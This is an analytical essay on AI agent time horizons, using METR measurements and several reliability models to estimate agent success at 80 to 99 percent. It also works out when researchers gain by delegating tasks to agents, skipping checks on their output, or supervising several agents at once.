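The 80% horizon nearly doubles from one curve to the other, but the speedup rises by less than a fifth on a one-hour task and hardly changes on four-hour and eight-hour tasks. The curve is fairly flat in this range, so a small difference in the success rate causes a large difference in the task length at which it crosses 80%. The curve is therefore more reliable for deciding whether to delegate a four-hour task than for finding the exact 80% horizon.

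### Does human time measure difficulty?

Both horizons rest on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are steadily harder for agents. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated the shape of the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time from the data, rather than assuming it was a straight line.

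The relationship was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. For an AI agent, a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The 80% horizons of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and GPT-5 all fall in the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty barely changes across that range, a model's success rate barely changes either, and the point where it crosses 80% is hard to locate. So the 2025 80% horizons are probably less informative than they look. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is beyond this region.

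Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on unseen task families better than a straight-line model on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement was for models with 50% horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those models' horizons moved outside METR's original margins of error. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same.

Jonas Moss argues in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on a one-hour task of typical difficulty. It might succeed 95 percent of the time on a task that is easier by a certain amount, and 47 percent of the time on one that is harder by the same amount. The average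 of those two rates is 71 percent, which is below 80.

The arithmetic is right, but METR fits its curve to results from hard and easy tasks together, so the curve should already reflect much of this variation. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models lets difficulty vary among tasks of the same length and averages over it. If METR's approach were off by a factor of ten for the strongest AI models, this statistical model should have produced a very different curve for them, and it did not. Moss also thinks the correction would change forecasts by no more than about a year. At the current rate of growth, agents' time horizons would increase tenfold in 12 months.

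The human times are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons without treating those times as exact. METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes a task look shorter than it is if many people gave up on it. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

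If that error applied to Opus 4.6, its 50 percent horizon could be from about 5 to 28 hours. Its predicted success rate on an eight-hour task would then range from 44 to 68 percent, and the speedup from about 1.2 to 1.6. Delegating the task saves time at both ends of this range, but the amount saved is quite uncertain.

Doubling times are much more robust, changing by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because an error that overstates every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look too short compared with the others and could make the doubling time wrong too.

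Horizon estimates are also uncertain because there are few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon. Of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. The longer tasks in the November update should help, but as Nguyen and Fithian point out, difficulty may not keep rising with length in the same way on tasks of several days or weeks.

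### Using a horizon to decide what to delegate

Horizons are good for comparing models and following progress. Nguyen and Fithian scored each model's ability without converting difficulty into hours, and after rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The order of the models and the general trend are therefore more trustworthy than the number of hours given for any one model.

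A researcher using METR's time horizons should measure a task by how long it would take a capable newcomer. METR's contractors are new to each task, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who knows the project. Suppose a job would take the researcher two hours but a capable newcomer eight. The standard curve for Opus 4.6 predicts a 74 percent success rate on two-hour tasks and 56 percent on eight-hour tasks, so the researcher should use 56 percent. With the usual time overhead, the expected speedup is then 1.35, compared with 1.8 at the 74 percent rate.

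Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculates 50% and 80% horizons for a set of mathematical programming problems, but warns that such figures depend on who set the human times, the type of task and the mix of attempts. Naam finds that estimated 80% horizons on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times as long as those from OpenAI's and Google's internal work.

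A researcher's own experience with similar tasks can be a better guide than either horizon, because agents tend to get the same result each time they repeat a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent predicted by a METR-style curve if attempts were independent. A researcher who regularly delegates the same kind of one-hour job will often learn within a few attempts whether the agent can do it.

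## How long a task can an agent do at 90 or 99 percent reliability?

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 90% horizon is probably between 20 minutes and two hours, and its 99% horizon could be anywhere from 20 seconds to 10 minutes. These ranges are wide because METR's suite has too few tasks to measure low failure rates, so the estimates depend on which curve is assumed.

### Chains of steps

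A longer task usually has more steps, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and every step has to be right, its chance of completing *N* steps is *q*^*N*. With *q* at 99 percent, the agent completes 10 steps 90 percent of the time, 100 steps 37 percent of the time and 500 steps less than 1 percent of the time. To complete 100 steps with 99 percent reliability, it could make only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

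Errors compound in the same way when a researcher builds each delegated result on the last. Ten results in a row are all right 35 percent of the time if each has a 90 percent chance of being right, and 90 percent of the time if each has a 99 percent chance.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls *q*^*N* "only a baseline", because an agent can notice a mistake and fix it. An agent that makes a mistake on 2 percent of steps and never fixes any completes a 100-step task 13 percent of the time. If it fixes half of its mistakes, which helps as much as making half as many, that rises to 37 percent. If it fixes nine in ten, it rises to 82 percent.

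Agents seem to be bad at correcting their own mistakes. Across 2,518 recorded attempts at tasks, they often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. In another set of repeated runs, an agent whose last action departed from the usual sequence was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it again on the next action.

Mistakes can also cluster in the same runs, so that an agent completes long tasks more often than the formula predicts. If an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and gets every step of that run wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes, it gets 90 percent of steps right and completes 90 percent of tasks, however many steps they have.

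### A constant chance of failure

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (Forethought, May 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the idea of a chain to METR's first results. His model measures the chain in human working time, so nobody has to decide what counts as a step. It assumes that the agent's hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. Under this assumption, an agent that has done ten hours' worth of a task is as likely to fail in the next hour as it was in the first.

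A task that is twice as long then consists of two stretches that the agent has to get through, so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time on two-hour tasks should succeed 64 percent of the time on four-hour tasks and 41 percent of the time on eight-hour tasks. In general, for a task of length *t* and an agent with a 50% horizon of *h*:

*p* = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

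This is the formula for radioactive decay, with the agent's 50% horizon as the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

horizon at *p* = *h* × ln(*p*) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because an agent with an 80 percent chance of getting through each stretch of a task has a 0.8³, or 51 percent, chance of getting through three. The chance falls to a half after about seven stretches at 90 percent and about 70 at 99 percent, so the 90% and 99% horizons are about 1/7 and 1/70 of the 50% horizon. Each further nine (99.9 percent, 99.99 percent and so on) divides the horizon by another ten.

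Ord also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 80 percent reliability on tasks of a given length about one year after reaching 50 percent, 90 percent after about two years, and 99 percent after about four. If horizons now double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, the waits would be about 6, 10 and 22 months.

The constant-hazard curve fitted METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter. It predicted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon, and METR estimated 0.25. For Claude Opus 4.6, though, METR's estimate of this ratio is only about 0.1.

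The constant-hazard model did not fit METR's human contractors well even in 2025. They succeeded on about half of tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would mean they succeeded on about 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but the actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the result could come from combining results from people of different ability.

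### A falling chance of failure

Hamilton (2026), in a blog post called *Peto's Paradox and the Future of AI Agents*, tested whether the hazard rate changes during a task. The post replaces Ord's curve with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how machine parts fail. It adds one number, the shape *k*:

*p* = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*)

If *k* is 1, this is Ord's formula. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. If *k* is 0.6, the hazard rate ten hours into a task is about 40 percent of what it was after one hour.

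Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model and for METR's human contractors. The strongest models had shapes between 0.6 and 0.9, and the humans had a shape of about 0.37, which means the humans' hazard rate fell faster. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail afterwards, while agents keep making occasional errors.

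These results persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. The shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone was not convincing, because a more flexible curve always fits at least as well. Ord puts the typical shape parameter for agents at about 0.6.

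If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower shape does worse on tasks shorter than that horizon and better on longer ones. The next table compares three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

| Task length by hand | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | Human shape (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 93% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 76% |
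| 4 hours | 79% | 70% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A falling hazard rate is therefore not always an advantage. The worker with the human shape succeeds about three times as often as the typical agent on a task that would take three working weeks, but fails about twice as often on a 15-minute task.

Hamilton found no sign that larger or better models have a lower shape. They have longer horizons because their hazard rate is lower throughout the task. If this pattern continues, horizons at every success rate will grow by the same factor, and agents will take much longer to reach 99 percent reliability on long tasks than Ord first calculated. With a shape of 0.6 and horizons doubling every 3.6 months, agents would reach 99 percent on tasks of a given length about three years after they reached 50 percent, instead of 22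 months.

### From 12 hours to 37 seconds

The table gives horizons at higher success rates, calculated with the same formulas from a 50% horizon of 12 hours, which is roughly that of Opus 4.6. The last two columns use METR's logistic curve, one with the slope METR fitted to Opus 4.6 and the other with the steeper slope METR gets by assuming all models have the same slope.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | METR's curve, Opus 4.6's slope | METR's curve, shared slope |
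|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours | 1.2 hours | 2.3 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 31 minutes | 18 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |

The highest estimate is about three times the lowest at 80 percent, six times at 90 percent and 30 times at 99 percent.

The Weibull shape and METR's slope measure different things, although both happen to be 0.6 in the middle columns. When both curves are fitted to the same results, the Weibull curve usually gives a shorter horizon at high reliability. Ord says the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is 1/20 as long as METR's. The Weibull horizon in the table is longer only because it uses a typical shape, while METR's curve for Opus 4.6 is unusually flat.

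The two curves fit the data about equally well. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that both predicted results similarly well on task families left out of the fit. The curves nearly coincide between 20 and 80 percent success. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before looking at the data, but concludes that 99 percent horizons are deeply uncertain.

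Still, in every column, the tasks this agent can do at 99 percent reliability are hardly worth delegating. A 37-second task takes longer to describe than to do, and even a 10-minute task is barely worth the trouble. On a half-hour task, the agent would succeed about 97 percent of the time with a constant hazard rate and about 90 percent with the Weibull curve. A researcher who needs 99 percent reliability on tasks worth delegating therefore has to check the results or find a kind of task on which the agent does better than average.

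Newer agents can do longer tasks at each success rate. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, its 90% horizon would be about 6 hours with a constant hazard rate and 1.7 hours with the Weibull curve. Its 99% horizon would be 35 minutes with a constant hazard rate and 2 minutes with the Weibull curve. A horizon of 35 minutes would be long enough for some tasks that people might delegate.

### Does the hazard rate really fall?

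Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve can't show whether an agent's hazard rate falls during a task. The curve compares different tasks, and some tasks of a given length are harder than others. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it is constant within each task.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, but its half-life is 4 hours on half of them and 40 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 72 percent on four-hour tasks, 56 percent on eight-hour tasks and 47 percent on 12-hour tasks. From those averages, the agent appears to have a 72 percent chance of getting through the first four hours, 78 percent for the next four and 84 percent for the four after that. The apparent improvement arises entirely because the agent fails early more often on the hard tasks, so the tasks still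 running are mostly easy ones.

Ord had mentioned this possibility for the human data. Zhao proves that it applies to any METR curve with a slope of 1 or less, including Opus 4.6's. The same curve could even come from tasks on which the agent's hazard rate rises.

Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. With a constant hazard rate, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice as to complete a two-hour version once. If the hazard rate falls during a task, the agent is less likely to fail in the second hour than in the first, so two successes on the short task should be less common than one success on the long one. They should be more common if the hazard rate rises. This holds even when some tasks are harder than others, because both runs are of the same task.

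Zhao applied the test to METR's records of individual runs and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard rate for any model. In METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate for the five strongest models. In the newer data, they pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of them when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's calculation that an agent's 50% horizon becomes about 2.4 times shorter if the agent has to succeed on four runs out of four, compared with four times shorter under a constant hazard rate.

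The evidence that the hazard rate rises is weaker than the case against inferring that it falls. Runs of the same task may share hidden causes of failure, such as a fault in the testing system, which would make repeated successes look too common. The test also depends on a two-hour task being like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks are harder from the start, the agent's failure rate could rise faster than task length even if the hazard rate doesn't rise during any one task. To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same tasks cut off at several lengths.

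None of this changes the average success rate at a given task length, so the Weibull curve can still summarize METR's results well. But it affects how a researcher should supervise an agent. If the hazard rate really fell during a task, the researcher could check the agent's work less closely after a good first hour. If the apparent fall comes from differences between tasks, it would be more useful to record which kinds of task the agent can do. If mistakes build up, the last part of a long task needs the most careful checking.

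### What it would take to measure 99 percent

METR does not publish 99% horizons. It expects them to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, but says measuring them would require many more tasks. Those tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time reliably.

In a January note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. A few dozen are not enough, because an agent that succeeds 97 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of passing 30 tasks in a row, so a perfect score on 30 tasks hardly distinguishes it from one that succeeds 99 percent of the time. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time has only about a 5 percent chance of passing 300 in a row, so a perfect score on 300 tasks is good evidence that an agent succeeds at least that often.

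METR's 228-task suite is far too small for this. If each band covered a fourfold range of task lengths, covering the suite's full range would take about eight bands and 2,400 tasks. Telling the Weibull and logistic curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take even more tasks, over 10,000 to 20,000 by Hamilton's estimate.

Running a few tasks many times would not help. Kwa warns that overly similar or unrealistic tasks may not include whatever would make the agent fail in actual use.

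The tasks also need to be almost free of errors. If 2 percent of them are broken or scored wrongly, even a perfect agent can score at most 98 percent, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Kwa therefore says that such errors must affect far less than 1 percent of tasks. Errors in the human completion times distort the 99% horizon too, as they do the 80% horizon. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29 percent of its tasks.

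METR's standard curve also makes no allowance for agents' occasional failures on trivial tasks. In its March 2026 analysis, METR tried a version that caps success at 99.5%, based partly on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and slope stayed the same, this cap would cut its 99% horizon from about 20 seconds to 6 seconds and leave it with no 99.9% horizon.

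### Comparing agents with people

If people fail trivial tasks once in 100 or 200 attempts, and long ones much more often, a fixed standard of 99 percent reliability may be stricter than what anyone expects of a colleague. An alternative is to compare agents with people at each task length. An agent's human-relative horizon is then the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as a person.

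METR recorded when its contractors failed as well as how long they took when they succeeded, so their reliability can be compared with GPT-5's. The contractors' 50% horizon was 98 minutes, shorter than GPT-5's 137 minutes. But their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, and GPT-5 was more reliable only on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours. At that length, both succeeded only about 36 percent of the time, so "human-level reliability" in this sense can be far below what a researcher needs.

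For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, which is useless as an estimate of how long a task the model can do. Opus 4.5's success rate falls with task length almost exactly as fast as the contractors' does, so the two curves are nearly parallel and meet only at that length. The figure does mean that the model was more reliable than the contractors at every length METR tested.

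The main objection is that the result depends on how well the people perform. METR's contractors did not know the projects, may not have had strong reasons to persist with the hardest tasks, and according to Kwa often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. METR's fitted curve puts their success rate on 16-hour tasks at only 22 percent. If better-motivated people succeeded on 50 percent of them, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would drop from 444 billion minutes to 36 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model released at about the same time, would drop from 440 minutes to 39 and would then rank above Opus 4.5.

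A human-relative horizon could help a research group decide whether to give a task to an agent or to a new contractor, if the group measured people like those it would hire. It can't replace the success rate in the speedup formula, because a researcher has to deal with every agent failure, no matter how often a person would have failed at the same task. But the formula assumes the researcher always succeeds by hand. On tasks where the researcher might also fail, working by hand takes more time per good result than it predicts, so an agent can be worth using at a lower success rate.

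## What changes when agents can work without supervision?

In the ten-task example, a researcher with a perfect agent still spends 24 hours, 20 of them checking results that are all correct. If the researcher could safely skip the checks, only the four hours of describing tasks would remain, and the speedup would rise from 3.3 to 20.

If agents keep improving at their recent rate, the speedup in this example would more than double within five to nine months of the point where the researcher can stop checking their work. That is fast but not immediate, and there are good reasons to expect a slower gain across a whole research group.

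### When to stop checking

A researcher who stops checking saves *c* on every task, but every failure then becomes an undetected error. Let *L* be the total human time lost to such an error, including redoing the task, divided by the time the task takes by hand. If an error in an eight-hour task takes two working weeks to find and undo, *L* is 10. If ten people each lose two weeks to it, *L* is 100.

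The expected human time per task is then:

with a check: *s* + *c* + (1 − *p*)

without a check: *s* + (1 − *p*) × *L*

Each time the agent fails, the check replaces a loss of *L* with a loss of 1, so it saves *L* − 1. Leaving it out saves time when that saving, multiplied by the failure rate, is smaller than *c*. In terms of the success rate, this means:

*p* > 1 − *c*/(*L* − 1)

When *c* is 0.25, the threshold is 97.2 percent if *L* is 10 and 99.7 percent if *L* is 100. The table shows the speedup without checks and the speedup if the researcher checks everything and catches every failure.

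| Cost of an undetected error | Stop checking above | Speedup at 90% | At 99% | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the task | 75% | 4.0 | 14 | 19 |
| 10 times | 97.2% | 0.95 | 6.7 | 17 |
| 100 times | 99.7% | 0.1 | 0.95 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times | 99.97% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Researcher checks everything | n/a | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

If an undetected error wastes ten times as long as the task would take without an agent, a researcher whose agent is 99 percent reliable can raise the speedup from 3.2 to 6.7 by not checking its work. If the agent is 90 percent reliable, a researcher who doesn't check its work would be faster without it.

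At the threshold success rate of 97.2 percent, the speedup is about 3.1 and the researcher spends the same time with or without the check. Above the threshold, where the researcher can stop checking, each extra percentage point of success saves 10 percent of the time the task takes by hand, compared with 1 percent when the researcher checks everything.

If METR's horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, an agent's success rate on tasks of a given length would go from 90 to 97.2 percent in about seven months with a constant hazard rate, or 11 months with a typical Weibull curve. That would raise the speedup only from 2.5 to 3.1. Reaching 99 percent would take another five to nine months and raise the speedup to 6.7.

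This also helps explain Kwa's statement, in the January note for METR, that some tasks need a success rate of 98 percent or more. With the usual checking time, checking stops being worthwhile at 98 percent if an undetected error loses 13.5 times as much time as the task takes, or 108 hours for an eight-hour task. But Kwa was writing about tasks that are hard to verify. If a result can't be checked at all, the choice is between trusting the agent and doing the task by hand, and the break-even success rate is 1 − (1 − *s*)/*L*. That is 90.5 percent if *L* is 10, and 98 percent if *L* is 47.5, which is a loss of nearly ten working weeks for an eight-hour task.

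A check that misses some failures is less useful, so a researcher should drop it at a lower level of agent reliability, though improving the check may be wiser. If it catches only 70 percent of failures, the threshold for dropping it at *L* = 10 falls from 97.2 to 96 percent.

*L* is the hardest number to estimate, partly because it depends on how much other checking people do. Suppose people check the later tasks that use a faulty result, and each task has a one in ten chance of exposing the fault. On average, ten tasks go wrong before anyone notices. If nobody checks the later tasks either, and the chance falls to one in 50, an average of 50 tasks go wrong, and the threshold rises from about 97 to 99.5 percent. A group that stops all checking therefore needs much more reliable agents than one researcher who skips a check while colleagues keep checking.

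However, if agents can redo the spoiled work, people only have to describe it again, so the human time lost may be small even when 50 tasks go wrong. The remaining losses are computing power, delay and any decisions people based on the wrong result.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Researchers who study human-robot teams ran into the limits of human attention long before there were AI agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once:

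fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working well enough after a person last attended to it. Interaction effort is roughly how long the person must then spend attending to it. If a robot needs one minute of attention and then works for nine, one person can keep ten robots busy.

Suppose an agent works for four hours on each eight-hour task in the worked example. A person spends 2.4 hours describing the task and checking the result, so the fan-out is (2.4 + 4)/2.4, or about 2.7. Without checks, the person spends only 0.4 hours on each task, and the fan-out is 11.

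The speedup of 20 already assumes that the researcher has something useful to do while an agent works. Fan-out is the number of agents needed to keep the researcher busy, here 11, so running 11 agents doesn't multiply the speedup by 11. A researcher who runs only one agent and waits for it spends 4.4 hours on an eight-hour task, a speedup of 1.8.

Olsen and Goodrich warn that the formula overestimates fan-out, because interaction effort rises with the number of robots. A person has to choose which robot to attend to, work out what situation it is in, plan what it should do and turn the plan into instructions. They think working out the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are.

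If each agent a researcher runs adds two minutes to the time needed to attend to any of them, the fan-out without checks falls from 11 to about 7. If agents could work for 40 hours at a time instead of four, the fan-out would be about 30, rather than the 101 given by the simple formula. A tenfold increase in how long agents can work alone would then let one person run about four times as many.

A long neglect time isn't always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot that is slowed down needs attention less often but is no more useful. The same goes for an agent that spends ten hours on something it could have done in one. Trust also affects neglect time, since people step in sooner when they doubt a robot's abilities.

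The formula also gives an estimate of how much attention agents take. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measured how many robots people kept active and for how long, then calculated the interaction effort. If a developer keeps five agents busy and each works for 20 minutes between messages, the interaction effort is 20/(5 − 1), or five minutes per message. Research groups could do this calculation with logs from their coding tools.

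The case for a sudden gain is that this limit could disappear. A laboratory with 100 researchers could keep about 270 agents busy if people check everything and about 1,100 if they don't. If agents also chose and described the next tasks, interaction effort would fall towards zero and the formula would give no limit. The amount of research would then depend on how many agents the laboratory could afford to run, and computing power is easier to add quickly than skilled researchers.

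Even with unlimited human attention, adding more robots eventually stops helping. In one of Olsen and Goodrich's examples, there are only two targets to reach, so a third robot has nothing to do. In another, all the robots start in the same corner and get in each other's way. Research agents could run out of good ideas to test, make conflicting changes to the same code, or have to wait for the same chips.

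### Why the gain may be gradual

An undetected error wastes far more time in some kinds of research task than in others, so researchers would stop checking agents' work gradually, one kind of task at a time. Suppose a researcher divides their work equally among five kinds of task, in which an undetected error wastes 2, 5, 10, 30 and 100 times as long as the task takes, and checks the agent's work only where checking saves time.

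| Success rate | Speedup if every error costs 10 times the task | Speedup on the mixed work |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 98% | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 99.5% | 10 | 6.8 |
| 99.9% | 17 | 13 |

On the mixed work, the gains start earlier but grow more slowly. At 99.5 percent reliability, the researcher still checks the work where errors would do the most damage, and those checks take about a third of the remaining human time.

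The agent's success rate will also differ between kinds of work, which spreads the change out further. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, agents will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks. An agent like that could take on huge projects that have good automatic tests and still need close supervision on a week-long project that lacks them.

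Researchers also have to establish that an agent has passed the threshold. If the threshold is 97.2 percent, an agent right at it has a 5 percent chance of getting 106 results right in a row, so a researcher would want at least that many consecutive correct results before dropping the checks. At two hours per check, this would take about five weeks of work. A threshold of 99.7 percent would require about 1,200 results and 2,400 hours, more than a working year. Researchers would have to start again for a new model or a new kind of task. A large group can share the work, and automatic tests can replace some of it, but agents will often pass the threshold well before researchers have enough evidence to show it.

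Checking a random sample of results shows whether the success rate is still above the threshold, and a small sample can reveal a sudden drop. However, if all results are equally likely to be wrong, the time saved by checking half of them is exactly halfway between the time saved by checking all and by checking none, so one of those extremes always saves at least as much time.

Kwa warns that rarer failures may each take more human work. This would be a bigger problem for a researcher who leaves the agent unsupervised than for one who checks everything. Suppose that when the agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, an undetected error wastes ten times as much time as the task takes. If that loss doubled every time the failure rate halved, the average loss per task would never fall, and skipping the checks would never save time. If the loss grew by half each time, skipping the checks would save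 time only once the agent succeeded about 99.6 percent of the time, compared with 97.2 percent if the loss stayed the same.

Computing power may also limit how much unsupervised agents speed up research. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine the most extreme version of unsupervised work. Every employee gets 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times faster, which multiplies the company's mental work by 900, while computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. The researchers thought AI progress might go 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed how uncertain they were.

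Most interviewees saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power. Agents would help more with small experiments than with large ones, because most of the work in a small experiment is writing the code. But some methods work only at large scale. One example from the interviews is training on human feedback, which helps large language models but may not help small ones.

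More thinking could also get more out of the same chips. The researchers mentioned catching subtle mistakes, stopping hopeless experiments early and choosing better ones as ways to do this, but disagreed about how much it would help. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noisy data limits how much anyone could improve on their choices.

If progress grows as a fixed power of the amount of mental work, these estimates mean that doubling the work speeds up progress by 7 to 36 percent. Multiplying research labour by 2.7, as in the move from a speedup of 2.5 to one of 6.7, would then speed up progress by about 10 to 55 percent. This calculation is rough, since it relies on five people's guesses in March 2024 about a scenario far beyond anything they had seen, but it shows how a large increase in time saved could produce a much smaller increase in progress.

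Greater reliability also helps less when computing power, rather than people's time, limits the number of experiments. The number of useful results is then proportional to the share of experiments that succeed, so raising an agent's success rate from 90 to 99 percent increases output by only 10 percent.

### Failures that people can predict

A researcher who could tell which results were likely to be wrong could check only those. Suppose a warning sign flags a fifth of an agent's results, including 80 percent of the failures. If the agent succeeds 95 percent of the time and each missed error wastes ten times as long as the task would take, checking only the flagged results gives a speedup of 4.2, compared with 2.9 for checking everything and 1.8 for checking nothing. The researcher can therefore get well above the usual ceiling of 3.3 before the agent is reliable enough to leave alone.

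If the warning sign is no better than chance, the same policy gives a speedup of only about 2.0. The gain depends entirely on how well the sign separates good results from bad ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that success rates alone hide differences like this. Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people, the paper divides reliability into four parts. An agent should get the same result when it repeats a task (consistency), cope with small changes in its instructions or tools (robustness), recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability) and do limited damage when it fails (safety).

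The Princeton group tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents tried 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

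For each task, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on every task scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth has the same overall success rate but scores 1. The second agent is easier to leave unsupervised because its failures are predictable.

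Over 24 months of model releases, success rates rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and almost none on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools well, but rewording the instructions lowered some agents' scores considerably, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. Princeton University's *Key Findings* suggests this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

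The results on predictability matter most for selective checking. Newer models are better at estimating their overall success rate, but a researcher can't use that rate to decide which results to check. On the customer-service tasks, most models' confidence predicted their failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models could identify their failures to some extent, but this ability hadn't clearly improved over time.

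Failures could still be getting rarer despite these findings, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that a higher success rate would not automatically improve them. For a researcher who checks nothing, an agent that fails one time in 1,000 is far better than one that fails one time in ten, however unpredictable the failures are. The study used only two benchmarks, neither of them about machine learning research, and one setup for each. A researcher may have better warning signs than an agent's stated confidence, such as disagreement between two separate runs.

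In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate how rare failures would have to be before their predictability stopped mattering. For high-stakes work without supervision, they suggest a success rate of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, but doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. They expect each tenfold cut in the failure rate to be about as hard as the one before. If each cut took a year, an agent at 99 percent would need three more years to reach 99.999 percent.

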